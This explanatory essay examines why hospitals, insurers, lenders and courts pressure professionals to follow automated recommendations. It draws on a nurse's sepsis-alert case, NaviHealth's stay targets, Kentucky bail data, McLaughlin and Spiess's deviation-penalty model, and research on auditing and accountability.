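# Why institutions push professionals to hand decisions to automated systems: auditability, standard protocols and insurer preferences

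## Who decides, who answers for the decision, and who gains from automating it

Many decisions that professionals used to make alone now involve software. In hospitals, clinical decision support gives doctors and nurses alerts, scores or suggested orders about a particular patient. Health insurers use software in utilisation review, the check on whether care is medically necessary and whether the insurer will pay for it. This check is called prior authorisation when it happens before treatment. Lenders and insurers use automated underwriting systems, which assess applications and return answers such as "accept" or "refer". In each setting the system produces a recommendation, which is the action it proposes in a case, either stated outright or implied by a score. A professional's decision to act against the recommendation is called an override.

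Most of these professionals keep the formal power to override the software. Whether they use that power depends on how good the software is, and also on who reads the record afterwards, who pays if a patient is harmed or a loan defaults, and whom those people blame.

### A nurse, an alert and a protocol

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse told Hart to put her in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Euronews (2025) reported that the protocol called for a large dose. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter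 below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs, but the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. He refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The alert may well have been right. Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis, and Hart's objection was to the fluids. The software predicted an infection, a hospital protocol turned that prediction into an order, and a supervisor enforced it. The hospital would not discuss the case, but a spokesperson said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams. In a sense the case supports this, since Hart could refuse and did, but a doctor who happened to be within earshot settled the matter. The account is also Hart's own, and although the case ended well,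 nobody can know what would have happened if the woman had received the fluids.

### The parties around the professional

Several parties have a stake in a decision like Hart's, and most of them never meet the patient.

| Party | What it can observe | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Employer (hospital, insurer, lender) | Alerts, overrides, time per case, complaints | Wages, and often damages when staff make mistakes |
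| Payer (health insurer or public programme) | Claims, and whatever parts of the medical record it asks for | Treatment |
| Liability insurer | The file, mostly after someone has complained or sued | Legal defence and damages |
| Loan buyer | The loan file and the underwriting system's answer | The loan, and the loss if the borrower defaults |
| Client or patient | The outcome, and how the professional behaved | Fees or premiums, and any harm |
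| Regulator | Licences, complaints, inspections, records | Nothing in the single case, though it takes blame for scandals |

Nearly everyone in the middle column works from a record, as does the software. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse electronic medical records and miss things clinicians notice, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. The payer, the liability insurer and the regulator miss them too. Anyone who later judges the professional is therefore unlikely to know a fact that was missing from the system's inputs, unless the professional wrote it down. A dialysis catheter is easy to record, but Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health, sometimes worries about a patient because of how the skin looks or feels, which is much harder to defend on paper.

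The duty to answer for the decision stays with people. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works for doctors in England and Wales. The General Medical Council licenses and disciplines them, and the royal colleges set requirements for their progress through training. Each admitted patient has a named responsible consultant, but other members of the team can keep liability for their own part of a joint decision. Liability attaches to a professional position, and a court judges the person in that position against the standard of care, which is the conduct it expects of a reasonably competent professional. In England, the court asks what a reasonable body of practitioners in the same field would accept. A software vendor may face a claim over a faulty product, but the software holds no professional licence that a regulator could withdraw.

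Much of the gain from automating a decision goes to parties other than the professional who answers for it. Mount Sinai in New York uses an AI agent called Sofiya to phone patients before a stenting procedure, and the head of the unit told Scientific American that it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. A nurse at the hospital testified to the city council that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work. If both are right, the hospital has gained nursing time while its nurses remain responsible for the agent's work. Payers gain when recommendations shorten treatment, and loan buyers gain when files from hundreds of lenders meet the same criteria. Patients gain if an alert catches an infection that nobody had noticed. Professionals get some help with their work and some protection from blame.

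### Degrees of handing over

In the lightest form of automation, software gives advice. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical record, and one physician credited it with finding buried information that helped a team reach a cancer diagnosis. If a clinician ignores a tool like this, no action follows automatically.

A default is stronger than advice because the recommended action goes ahead unless somebody objects. Hart was working under a default. How much of a decision is handed over depends on the workplace as much as on the program. The same sepsis score can be advice on a ward where nurses may ignore it and a default on a ward where the protocol is to give fluids in response to it.

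In more automated arrangements, the system approves the straightforward cases and sends the rest to a person. An underwriting system that returns "accept" or "refer" can work this way, as can an insurer's claims software. The reviewer sees only cases that have already failed the system's test, so she never sees the ones it wrongly approved.

With full automation, nobody looks at the individual case before the decision takes effect. Some available systems come close to this. Scientific American describes software that can adjust a patient's oxygen flow or reorder an emergency triage queue with little human input. It also describes a pilot project in Utah that renews prescriptions through a chatbot, despite physician associations' objections to the loss of human oversight.

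Lawyers and engineers classify automated systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve, or can change, a system's output before it takes effect. A human on the loop oversees the process, and with the human off the loop the system runs without approval or oversight. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define a human in the loop somewhat more broadly, as any individual involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, and they point out that this definition doesn't require the human to be effective. They also show that whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. A lift has no human in the loop if the task is moving between floors on request, since lift operators are gone, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger makes most of the decisions. An insurer could similarly define the task as issuing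 denials and truthfully say that a doctor makes every one, while software determines which claims a doctor sees.

### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the right to make a decision and the duty to put one's name to it. Effective authority is control over what is decided. The same person usually has both, but can lose one and keep the other without any change to their job description.

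NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth company that managed nursing-home care for health insurers, used an algorithm to predict how long a patient would need to stay. It told Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and served as a guide. But STAT's *Denied by AI*, a summary of their series, reports that employees were under pressure to follow the predicted stays almost exactly or be fired, and that the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days projected. Patients' families have sued. In February 2026, the two sides were still arguing over what evidence the company must produce (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Response to Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026), so the families' claims remain allegations.

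Such a target leaves little room for judgment. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applies to the average, a reviewer can allow one patient more time and another less. Fifty patients with 20-day projections have 1,000 projected days between them, so the reviewer can add ten days in total. One patient who needs two more weeks would exceed that allowance. The reviewer still signs every decision, and the company can still call the tool a guide.

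A low override rate does not prove that authority has moved, because reviewers may agree with a system that is usually right. A better test is how often a professional's disagreement changes the result. In an extreme example cited by Crootof and colleagues, US safety regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had given up control less than one second before impact, leaving the driver with full formal authority but no time to use it.

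### Three reasons to follow a system

A charge nurse who insists on following the protocol after a sepsis alert may believe that the alert is more reliable than the nurse at the bedside. Or she may find a warning on a screen hard to put out of her mind, or fear for her career if the patient died after staff ignored the alert and an inquiry followed. An onlooker would see the same behaviour in all three cases.

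McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model that separates the information in a recommendation from the pressure to obey it. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as jailing or releasing a defendant, or ordering or skipping a medical test. The algorithm and the human each have information the other lacks, so the human should give the recommendation some weight even without pressure to follow it. The model then adds a deviation penalty, which makes an error worse for the professional if she made it against the recommendation than if she made the same error by following it. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that this penalty may arise because institutions audit or criticise people who deviate, or because people feel losses more sharply than gains and measure both against the algorithm's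 recommendation. In both cases, the decision-maker agrees with the system too often and wastes information that only she has. The model is theoretical and does not establish how large the penalty is in any real court or hospital.

### The case for accuracy

Researchers have long tested the claim that formulas predict better than experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions about a person: clinical prediction, in which an expert thinks the case over, sometimes with colleagues, and statistical or mechanical prediction, in which a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the data. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a retrospective on his work, recounts that he had to argue, against an array of objections, that there was a real question to settle. Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies comparing the methods, depending on which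 qualified as relevant. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, by Pollock, quotes the book's conclusion that the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better in all but one.

In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published a much larger count, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, which pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies (between 45 and 64 of them), depending on the analysis. The share in which experts did better depends on how large a margin qualifies; Pollock also quotes a later preface to Meehl's book that puts it at no more than 5%. On those figures, the two methods tied or the formula was only slightly more accurate in about half the studies.

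Part of the explanation is probably noise, the unwanted variation that arises when different people, or the same person at different times, decide the same case. An equation always gives the same answer to the same inputs. Experts also seem to be better at gathering information than at combining it.

This is strong evidence, and it should make anyone wary of assuming that an override improves the decision. It is much weaker evidence about a case like Hart's, because the studies compared the expert alone with the formula alone, whereas an expert in a hospital sees the formula's output and can depart from it. Suppose a formula gets 80 cases in 100 right and a doctor gets 73. If she overrides it only in the three cases where she has seen something decisive that the formula lacks, and she is right each time, together they can reach 83. If she overrides it in thirty cases because her patients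 strike her as special, they will probably fall back towards 73. An average over whole studies doesn't show which kind of doctor a hospital employs, and rare cases barely affect it.

Results for the equations in these studies do not necessarily apply to the product a hospital has bought. According to Scientific American, later evaluations found that a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic was substantially less accurate than its marketing had claimed. Epic responds that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model, and that a second version performs better. Even an accurate prediction of sepsis would not have settled whether to give a dialysis patient a large dose of fluid.

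Pressure to follow a system can do good if the system is better on average and professionals override it too freely. But career pressure remains when the professional knows better. Someone who follows a system because it is accurate will override it when she has a decisive fact that it lacks. Someone with automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, will follow it even when nobody is watching. Someone protecting her job will follow it most closely where a manager, an auditor or a court can see what it recommended, whether or not she trusts it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that his colleagues have trouble trusting alerts from a central monitoring team, and he estimates that about half are false alarms. Kaiser says that its care teams make the decisions, but hospital policy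 requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

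## How a recommendation changes the cost of being wrong

McLaughlin and Spiess model the fear of blame mathematically. In their model, a principal, such as a hospital or a court system, designs the algorithm, and an agent, the professional, uses it. The principal first chooses a rule that converts the algorithm's information about a case into a recommendation, "safe" or "risky". The professional sees that recommendation, the file, and whatever she has noticed herself, such as how a defendant answers questions in court. She then takes the safe or the risky action, and the outcome afterwards turns out good or bad.

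A doctor is deciding whether to test a patient for a serious illness. Testing is the safe action and skipping the test is the risky one. Mistakenly testing a healthy patient costs c_I, in money, time and discomfort. Mistakenly skipping the test when the patient is ill costs c_II, which is usually much more. Correct decisions cost nothing. The hospital and the doctor agree on these costs, so they want the same decision in every case so far.

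Only the doctor feels the deviation penalty. If she skips a test that the software recommended, and the patient turns out to be ill, she bears an extra loss of Δ_II. If she orders a test when the software recommended skipping it, and the patient turns out to be healthy, she bears an extra Δ_I. A doctor who overrides the software and is right pays nothing. With illustrative values of c_I = 1, c_II = 3, Δ_I = 1 and Δ_II = 2, her losses are:

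| Software recommends | Doctor | Patient healthy | Patient ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | tests | 1 | 0 |
| Test | skips the test | 0 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Skip | tests | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| Skip | skips the test | 0 | 3 |

### Two doctors who act against their own judgement

Suppose the doctor has weighed everything, including the recommendation, and puts the chance of illness at p. Skipping the test then has an expected cost of p × c_II, and testing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. Without a penalty, she should test only if p is above c_I/(c_I + c_II), where the two expected costs are equal. Here that threshold is 25%.

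A recommendation to test raises the cost of a missed illness, so her threshold for testing falls to c_I/(c_I + c_II + Δ_II), or 1/6 (about 16.7%). If the recommendation is to skip the test, the cost of a needless test rises and her threshold increases to (c_I + Δ_I)/(c_I + c_II + Δ_I), or 2/5 (40%).

Suppose a doctor's final estimate is 20%. Counting only the costs she shares with the hospital, skipping the test costs 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average and testing costs 0.8, so she should skip it. But if the software recommended the test, skipping it would cost her 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, so she orders it even though her estimate is still 20%. A colleague whose final estimate is 30% should test, since testing costs 0.7 and skipping costs 0.9. If the software recommended skipping, testing would cost him 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so he skips it even though his estimate is still 30%.

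These are the doctor's final estimates, made after she has taken the software's recommendation into account. If she started at 35% and came down to 20% because she trusts the software, her final estimate is 20%. Any further effect the recommendation has on her decision comes from the penalty. In this example, the penalty matters only when her final estimate is between 16.7% and 40%, where the recommendation settles the decision. Outside that range, she does what she thinks best, whatever the software recommends.

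The two penalties are unlikely to be equal. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor who orders a needless test may annoy an insurer but will rarely face a malpractice suit over it. A lender who approves a loan against the system's advice may have to buy it back, but if he refuses a good loan, nobody can tell that it would have been repaid. McKay (2025) makes the same point about bail in *Who decides?*. A judge's mistake shows up only if she releases someone who then commits a crime or misses court. McKay describes a man in Kentucky who spent 83 days in jail in 2018 because he couldn't pay $7,500. If he would have come to court anyway, jailing him was a serious mistake, but nobody can prove it. If Δ_I is zero, the threshold after a "skip" recommendation returns to 25%, and all of the distortion is towards caution.

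If the penalty comes from feeling losses more sharply than gains, it would remain even if a hospital stopped auditing overrides. In that case, McLaughlin and Spiess can calculate its size. Someone who weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains behaves as if Δ_I were (λ − 1)c_I and Δ_II were (λ − 1)c_II. If λ is 2, the thresholds in the example become 14% and 40%.

Some workplaces penalize every override, whether or not it is a mistake. NaviHealth's reported target of keeping stays within 1% of the projection would have this effect, because a justified extra week uses up as much of the allowance as an unjustified one. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model of this case, a doctor who overrides a "test" recommendation incurs a fixed penalty d. The probability of illness at which she orders the test falls to (c_I − d)/(c_I + c_II), or to zero if that is negative, where c_I is the cost of an unnecessary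 test and c_II is the cost of missing an illness. If d exceeds c_I, she orders the test even when she is certain that the patient is healthy. A penalty on errors alone wouldn't lead her to do this, because when she is certain, she doesn't expect to be wrong.

### What happens to the doctor's own information

McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the damage with a simple invented example. Every patient has two clues, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the patient is ill if the clues add up to 1 or more. The doctor sees one clue and the software sees the other. The software recommends a test if its clue is above 0.5.

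The table below shows the average loss per patient in this world, using the costs from the example above. In the last row, the software gives a neutral answer, "don't know", when its clue falls in the middle third.

| Arrangement | No penalty | Penalties of 1 and 2 | Overwhelming penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Software recommends "test" or "skip" | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.500 |
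| Software can also answer "don't know" | 0.125 | 0.132 | 0.264 |

Without a penalty, the recommendation halves the doctor's losses. The moderate penalties reduce that gain by only about 8%, so a little undue deference does little harm if the software provides useful information. But with overwhelming penalties, the doctor overrides the recommendation only when she is certain. Her own clue then hardly ever affects the decision, and patients do worse than if the hospital had never bought the software.

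McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, for any fixed rule for making recommendations, a larger penalty never reduces the designer's losses and may increase them. They also prove that in some settings every possible recommendation is worse than none, which can happen if the penalties are very high and the professional has much more information than the machine.

The harm tends to be greatest in uncertain cases, because a professional who is sure of her judgment has no reason to fear a penalty. Hart could refuse the fluids with some confidence after seeing the catheter, but a nurse with only a vague worry is much more likely to keep it to herself if an override could count against her.

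### Withholding borderline recommendations

A designer who knows about the penalty can partly offset it, for instance by giving the distorting recommendation less often. If doctors are too afraid to override "test", the software should recommend tests in fewer cases than it otherwise would. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this is the right direction for small penalties, under some regularity assumptions. The best recommendation to give a person therefore isn't always the action the machine would choose if it were deciding alone.

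The neutral answer shows the doctor that the software's evidence is mixed, which is useful even if nobody fears blame. It also leaves her free to use her own clue, because there is no recommendation to go against. In the table, when penalties are overwhelming, it cuts the loss from 0.500 to 0.264, which is lower than the doctor's loss when she works alone. As a real example, McLaughlin and Spiess cite a sepsis algorithm from 2021 that can return "I don't know".

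Many systems give a risk score and no explicit recommendation, but this doesn't necessarily remove the penalty for deviating, because a doctor, and later a lawyer, may read a high score as advice to test. Suppose everyone treats 25% as the line. Scores of 24% and 26% give the doctor almost the same information about the patient, but only the second makes it risky for her to skip the test. If the system hides scores in a narrow band around the line, she loses very little information, and the implied advice disappears where her own knowledge is most likely to matter. Hiding a score could only make decisions worse if there were no penalty for deviating, but McLaughlin and Spiess show in an example that when there is one, hiding a narrow enough band improves decisions.

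This depends on the doctor inferring nothing from a missing score. If the staff learn that the software mostly omits scores for patients at higher risk, a missing score becomes a recommendation too.

### Bail in Kentucky

The penalty is hard to isolate in real data because software usually brings new information and new recommendations at the same time. If professionals change their behaviour, they may be responding only to the information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines a case in which the information came before the recommendations.

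The Kentucky algorithm was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, for example, and the lack of a verified local address added 2. Officers converted the total into a risk level of low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). Within 24 hours of booking, an officer described the case to a judge over the phone, and the judge decided in a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to get out of jail.

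Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before June 2011, when a new state law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override a recommendation by giving a reason, and saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

This law gave judges no new information about any defendant, so it should have changed nothing if recommendations matter only because they carry information about risk. But if a recommendation also protects a judge from blame, because she can point to the legislature if someone she released commits a crime, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones.

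Albright tested this on well over 100,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, using two methods. The first compared changes in lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants with those for high-risk defendants. The share receiving lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points in the lower-risk group, from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

The other method used only defendants near the cut-off. Someone who scored 13 received the recommendation and someone who scored 14 did not, although their assessed risk was almost the same. Lenient-bail rates on the two sides of the cut-off already differed by 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because the label changed from moderate to high. After the law, they differed by 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the lenient-bail rate among defendants who scored 14,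 which was 16%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before, so the recommendation may not explain all of the change in their decisions. Albright estimated how often judges had already used the risk level by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The level had 80% as much effect there before the law as after it, which suggests that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30% to 40%, near the cut-off where the recommendation changes.

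Albright also looked at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a label to see that these defendants are low risk, yet the rate of lenient bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%. I find this the most persuasive result in the paper because judges could learn so little from the label.

The estimated effect for marginal cases fell from 50% in Albright (2024), the March version of the same paper, to 40% in the November 2024 version. The data cover less than three months before the law took effect, so the estimate of the earlier gap at the cut-off is noisy, and every result near the cut-off depends on it. The direction of the effect looks much more certain than its size.

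Albright's results are "consistent with" judges wanting cover, and they rule out risk information as the main explanation, but they can't separate cover from respect for the legislature or the convenience of not having to give a reason. The study also tested only one side of the model, because the Kentucky law lowered c_II, the penalty a judge faces for a lenient mistake, when the judge followed the recommendation. If c_II falls from 3 to 2, for instance, the threshold for release rises from 25% to 33%. No judge in the study received a recommendation to be harsh, so the study can't show how much judges fear releasing someone against advice, a situation closer to that of a nurse who ignores a sepsis alert.

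Albright discusses two other studies that provide limited evidence. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that recommendations influenced sentences even when arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines had made them too high or too low, although a judge who trusted the arithmetic would have behaved in the same way. Hausman (2024) found that US immigration officials released half as many people after their system stopped recommending release, but its risk predictions changed at the same time.

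Judges applied the new leniency unequally. In the March 2024 version of the paper, lenient bail rose by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, although the two groups had received it at similar rates before the law. Most of the difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that the recommendation may have protected judges less from political criticism in more racially mixed places. If so, the penalty for following the same recommendation and being wrong can differ between counties. The 2025 version of the paper leaves this analysis out.

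### Judges who ignored or overrode the algorithm

In Kentucky, lenient bail rose from 31% to about half of low- and moderate-risk cases. Judges still rejected the recommendation for lenient bail about half the time, so any protection from blame it gave them was far from decisive.

Pennsylvania's judges went further and ignored their tool almost completely. The state introduced it in July 2020 to help judges find candidates for alternative sentences by estimating the risk of reconviction. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges, along with probation officers and sentencing commission staff. The judges called the tool "useless" and "a non-thing", and the commission found no effect on sentencing in its own early analysis. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, but they were probably more familiar with such tools than most judges, which makes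 their indifference more striking.

Pruss attributes this to organisational causes rather than a general distrust of algorithms, since even supporters of risk assessment disliked the tool. Counties had different habits about ordering pre-sentence reports, judges received poor information about the tool, and the commission had stripped it down after years of public opposition. An earlier version showed judges a risk score and where the defendant stood relative to others. The final version showed "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else.

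This is a problem for the view that professionals obey whatever appears on the screen, but less of a problem for McLaughlin and Spiess's model. The Pennsylvania tool recommended, at most, that the judge read another report. It showed the same words for the safest defendants and the most dangerous ones, so a journalist could hardly accuse a judge of ignoring a warning. Because there was so little to deviate from, Δ_I and Δ_II would both be close to zero, and the model would predict no pressure. But that reading comes after the fact, and Pruss's interviews were not designed to test it. A fair test would have compared judges who saw the stripped-down tool with judges who saw the full score.

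Letting professionals override an algorithm can make decisions less accurate. Albright cites a study of bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in which about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and they seemed to use relevant private information more and react less to dramatic events.

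McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the professional reads her own evidence correctly, so in their main model every override she gives up is a loss. If Angelova, Dobbie and Yang are right, most of the judges they studied don't meet that assumption. The "private information" those judges used was mostly noise, and they would have made better decisions without it.

But fear of blame may also explain some of the bad overrides. Albright notes their finding that judges became harsher after the arrest of an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The judges may have overestimated the danger, or they may have judged it correctly but worried about bad press. In the second case, fear of public blame was pushing them away from the algorithm.

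### When a deviation penalty improves decisions

A penalty can help if the professional's own view of the costs is skewed. If the doctor in the earlier example fears a missed illness so much that she counts its cost as 9 instead of 3, she tests everyone whose risk is above 10%, although the hospital wants a threshold of 25%. If the software recommends skipping the test and overriding that advice carries a penalty of Δ_I = 2, her threshold becomes (1 + 2)/(1 + 9 + 2), or 25%, so the penalty offsets her skewed view. This works only for patients whom the software recommends leaving untested. A penalty for overriding a recommendation to test would make her even more cautious.

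Kentucky's legislature seems to have had something like this in mind. It wanted to reduce the number of people in jail, and it set the cut-off at 14 points when 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Albright also cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) that handing bail decisions to an algorithm could cut jail populations by 42% without any increase in crime. If that is even roughly right, many judges were too cautious, and a push towards release was probably good. Someone who thinks the old level of caution was correct would see the same push as a distortion.

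A penalty for overriding the algorithm could also help judges like most of those studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, provided that the algorithm is better than the overrides the penalty prevents. The penalty also has to leave good overrides alone, but a flat penalty may deter them. It discourages people who are unsure, while a judge who is confidently wrong after reading about a violent crime may override anyway. A court that can tell which judges decide better than the algorithm would do better to give those judges more freedom than to penalise everyone equally.

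## Auditability: why a recorded rule is easier to defend than a judgement

A court can give its better judges more freedom only if it knows who they are, and it usually has to learn this from files. Files are good evidence of whether someone followed a rule but poor evidence of whether they judged well. Professionals know this when they make decisions.

### What an auditor can check

A complete audit trail, the stored record of a case, has seven fields.

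| Field | What an auditor can check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether the data match the chart or the pay slips | Anything that nobody entered |
| Rule or model version | Whether the approved version was running | Whether that version was any good |
| Recommendation | Whether the rule gives this answer for these inputs | Whether the answer suited this person |
| Decision | Whether the professional followed the recommendation | Whether she agreed with it |
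| Reason | Whether she gave one of an accepted kind | Whether it was her real reason |
| Time | Whether she met the deadline, and how long the file was open | What she did while it was open |
| Name | Whether she had the authority to sign | Whether she read the file |

In a case like Hart's, an auditor would see only a nurse disobeying a protocol, unless someone had entered the dialysis catheter.

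Checking whether someone followed a rule takes minutes. In Kentucky, a clerk who has never met the defendant can add up the points on the checklist, look at the judge's order and see whether a reason is on file.

Checking whether a judgement was good takes far longer than checking whether someone followed a rule. Good decisions sometimes end badly, so one outcome is weak evidence. When there are only two possible actions, an override is right exactly when the recommendation was wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer's overrides help when more than half of them are right. If 60% are right, an auditor needs the outcomes of about 190 overrides to have an 80% chance of telling the reviewer apart from someone tossing a coin, at the usual 5% significance level. At five overrides a month, that takes more than three years. Some outcomes, such as whether a jailed defendant would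 have come to court, can never be observed.

Researchers can overcome this problem by pooling the decisions of many people, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did for bail judges. Their method depended on comparing each judge's decisions with an algorithm's predictions, which shows that automation can also expose bad human judgement that would otherwise stay hidden. But an auditor with thirty files to review can't do that kind of study, and will check whether the rule was followed.

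### Effort moves to the measured part

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides her effort between two tasks and whose employer pays her according to a noisy measure of each. If one measure is nearly all noise, pay based on it would depend mostly on luck, so the employer bases her pay on the other. If the tasks also compete for her energy, a stronger reward for the measured task leads her to put less effort into the unmeasured one.

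A small invented example shows the mechanism. A reviewer spends *m* minutes per case on work that an auditor can see, such as matching the case to the rule and filling in fields. She spends *j* minutes on judgement, such as reading old notes or phoning the doctor. She cares about both, so she does some of each without any reward. Let *w* be the extra reward for the visible part, as a fraction of how much she already cares about it. She adds minutes to each task until another one isn't worth the effort:

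m + j/2 = 30(1 + w)

j + m/2 = 30

The left side of each equation is the effort that one more minute takes, which rises as she tires from either task. The right side is what that minute is worth to her. Solving the equations gives m = 20 + 40w and j = 20 − 20w.

| Reward for visible work (w) | Visible work | Judgement | Total | Value if judgement is worth three times as much per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
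| 0 | 20 min | 20 min | 40 min | 80 |
| 0.5 | 40 min | 10 min | 50 min | 70 |
| 1 | 60 min | 0 min | 60 min | 60 |

The employer sees people working longer and keeping better files while the value of the work falls by a quarter. An audit that penalises incomplete files has the same effect as the reward. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that employers should often weaken the incentive on the measured part of the work, sometimes to the point of paying a flat salary. One of their examples was teachers paid by test scores.

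In this example, the reward does good if a minute of judgement is worth less than two minutes of visible work. The two kinds of work can also help each other. A form with a box for kidney function may prompt a nurse to check for a problem that should change her decision, in which case rewarding a full form also improves her judgement.

### A click or a paragraph

In many systems, a reviewer can accept a recommendation with a click but must write a reason to override it. If a click takes ten seconds and a written reason takes five minutes, a reviewer who overrides 12 of the day's 60 recommendations spends almost an extra hour on them. McLaughlin and Spiess's model represents this extra work as a fixed penalty, *d*, which applies even when she is right to override.

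A doctor's written reason for overriding the system can also be used against her later. If the patient dies, it proves that she saw the warning and rejected it, whereas if she had clicked "agree", the file would contain no reasoning of hers to attack. This adds to the penalty for mistaken overrides. A good note can also be her best defence, and malpractice insurers encourage doctors to write one, but she has to write it before she knows how the case will end.

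Employers have a decent reason to ask for written explanations of overrides, since having to write one may stop the careless overrides that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found to be so common. But an auditor learns almost nothing from an explanation as short as "flight risk", which Kentucky accepted, so an institution that wants informative explanations has to make overriding take more effort.

### Why exposed institutions prefer rules

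Institutions have their own reasons to want decisions that look sound on the record. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to fixed, numerical methods when they lack outsiders' trust. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." A critic can easily call an official's discretion biased, but has more trouble making that charge against a calculation.

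His main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which had to defend its dams and harbours in Congress against railways, power companies and rival agencies. Under that pressure, the Corps helped turn cost-benefit analysis into a standard procedure. French state engineers made calculations too, but they belonged to a secure elite and kept more discretion. British actuaries told Parliament in the 1850s that no published formula could replace an experienced actuary's judgement of whether a life insurer was sound.

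If Porter is right, nurses and loan officers should face more pressure to follow a rule than people whose judgement outsiders already respect. Hart's case fits this, since a physician settled it.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors there often couldn't judge the work itself, so they inspected the organisation's own controls, and organisations responded by building controls that auditors could inspect. Power describes two ways this can go wrong. The paperwork may stop reflecting the work, as when a doctor ticks the box and carries on as before, or professionals may reshape their work to suit the audit, as when a doctor practises in whatever way leaves the best record.

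Both books interpret history, and neither measures how strong these pressures are. Almost anything that happened after an audit would fit one of Power's two outcomes. Experiments on accountability give a firmer idea of when auditing improves people's thinking.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

Process accountability means having to justify how you made a decision, and outcome accountability means answering for the result. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think hardest when they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to someone who is well informed, wants accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask, and whose opinion they don't know. If they know that person's opinion, they tend to move towards it. If they have already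 committed themselves, they mostly look for ways to defend what they did.

An audit of overrides does not meet the condition that people be unaware of their audience's opinion, because the institution's preferred answer is on the screen. Lerner and Tetlock's review therefore suggests that such an audit will produce conformity more than careful thought. An auditor who also questioned people about cases where they had agreed with the system would come closer to the conditions that encourage careful thought.

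Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability, but later ones found limits to it. In 2011, Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga asked people to predict a result from several clues. Process accountability improved their judgement when the clues simply added up, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Hart's case was of the second kind, because the right treatment for low blood pressure depended on whether the woman's kidneys worked.

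In a study published in 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters who answered for accuracy outperformed those who answered for their process, and the gap grew over time, though the process group shared more useful knowledge with others. However, lenders and hospitals often don't get the clear and fairly quick feedback that forecasters do.

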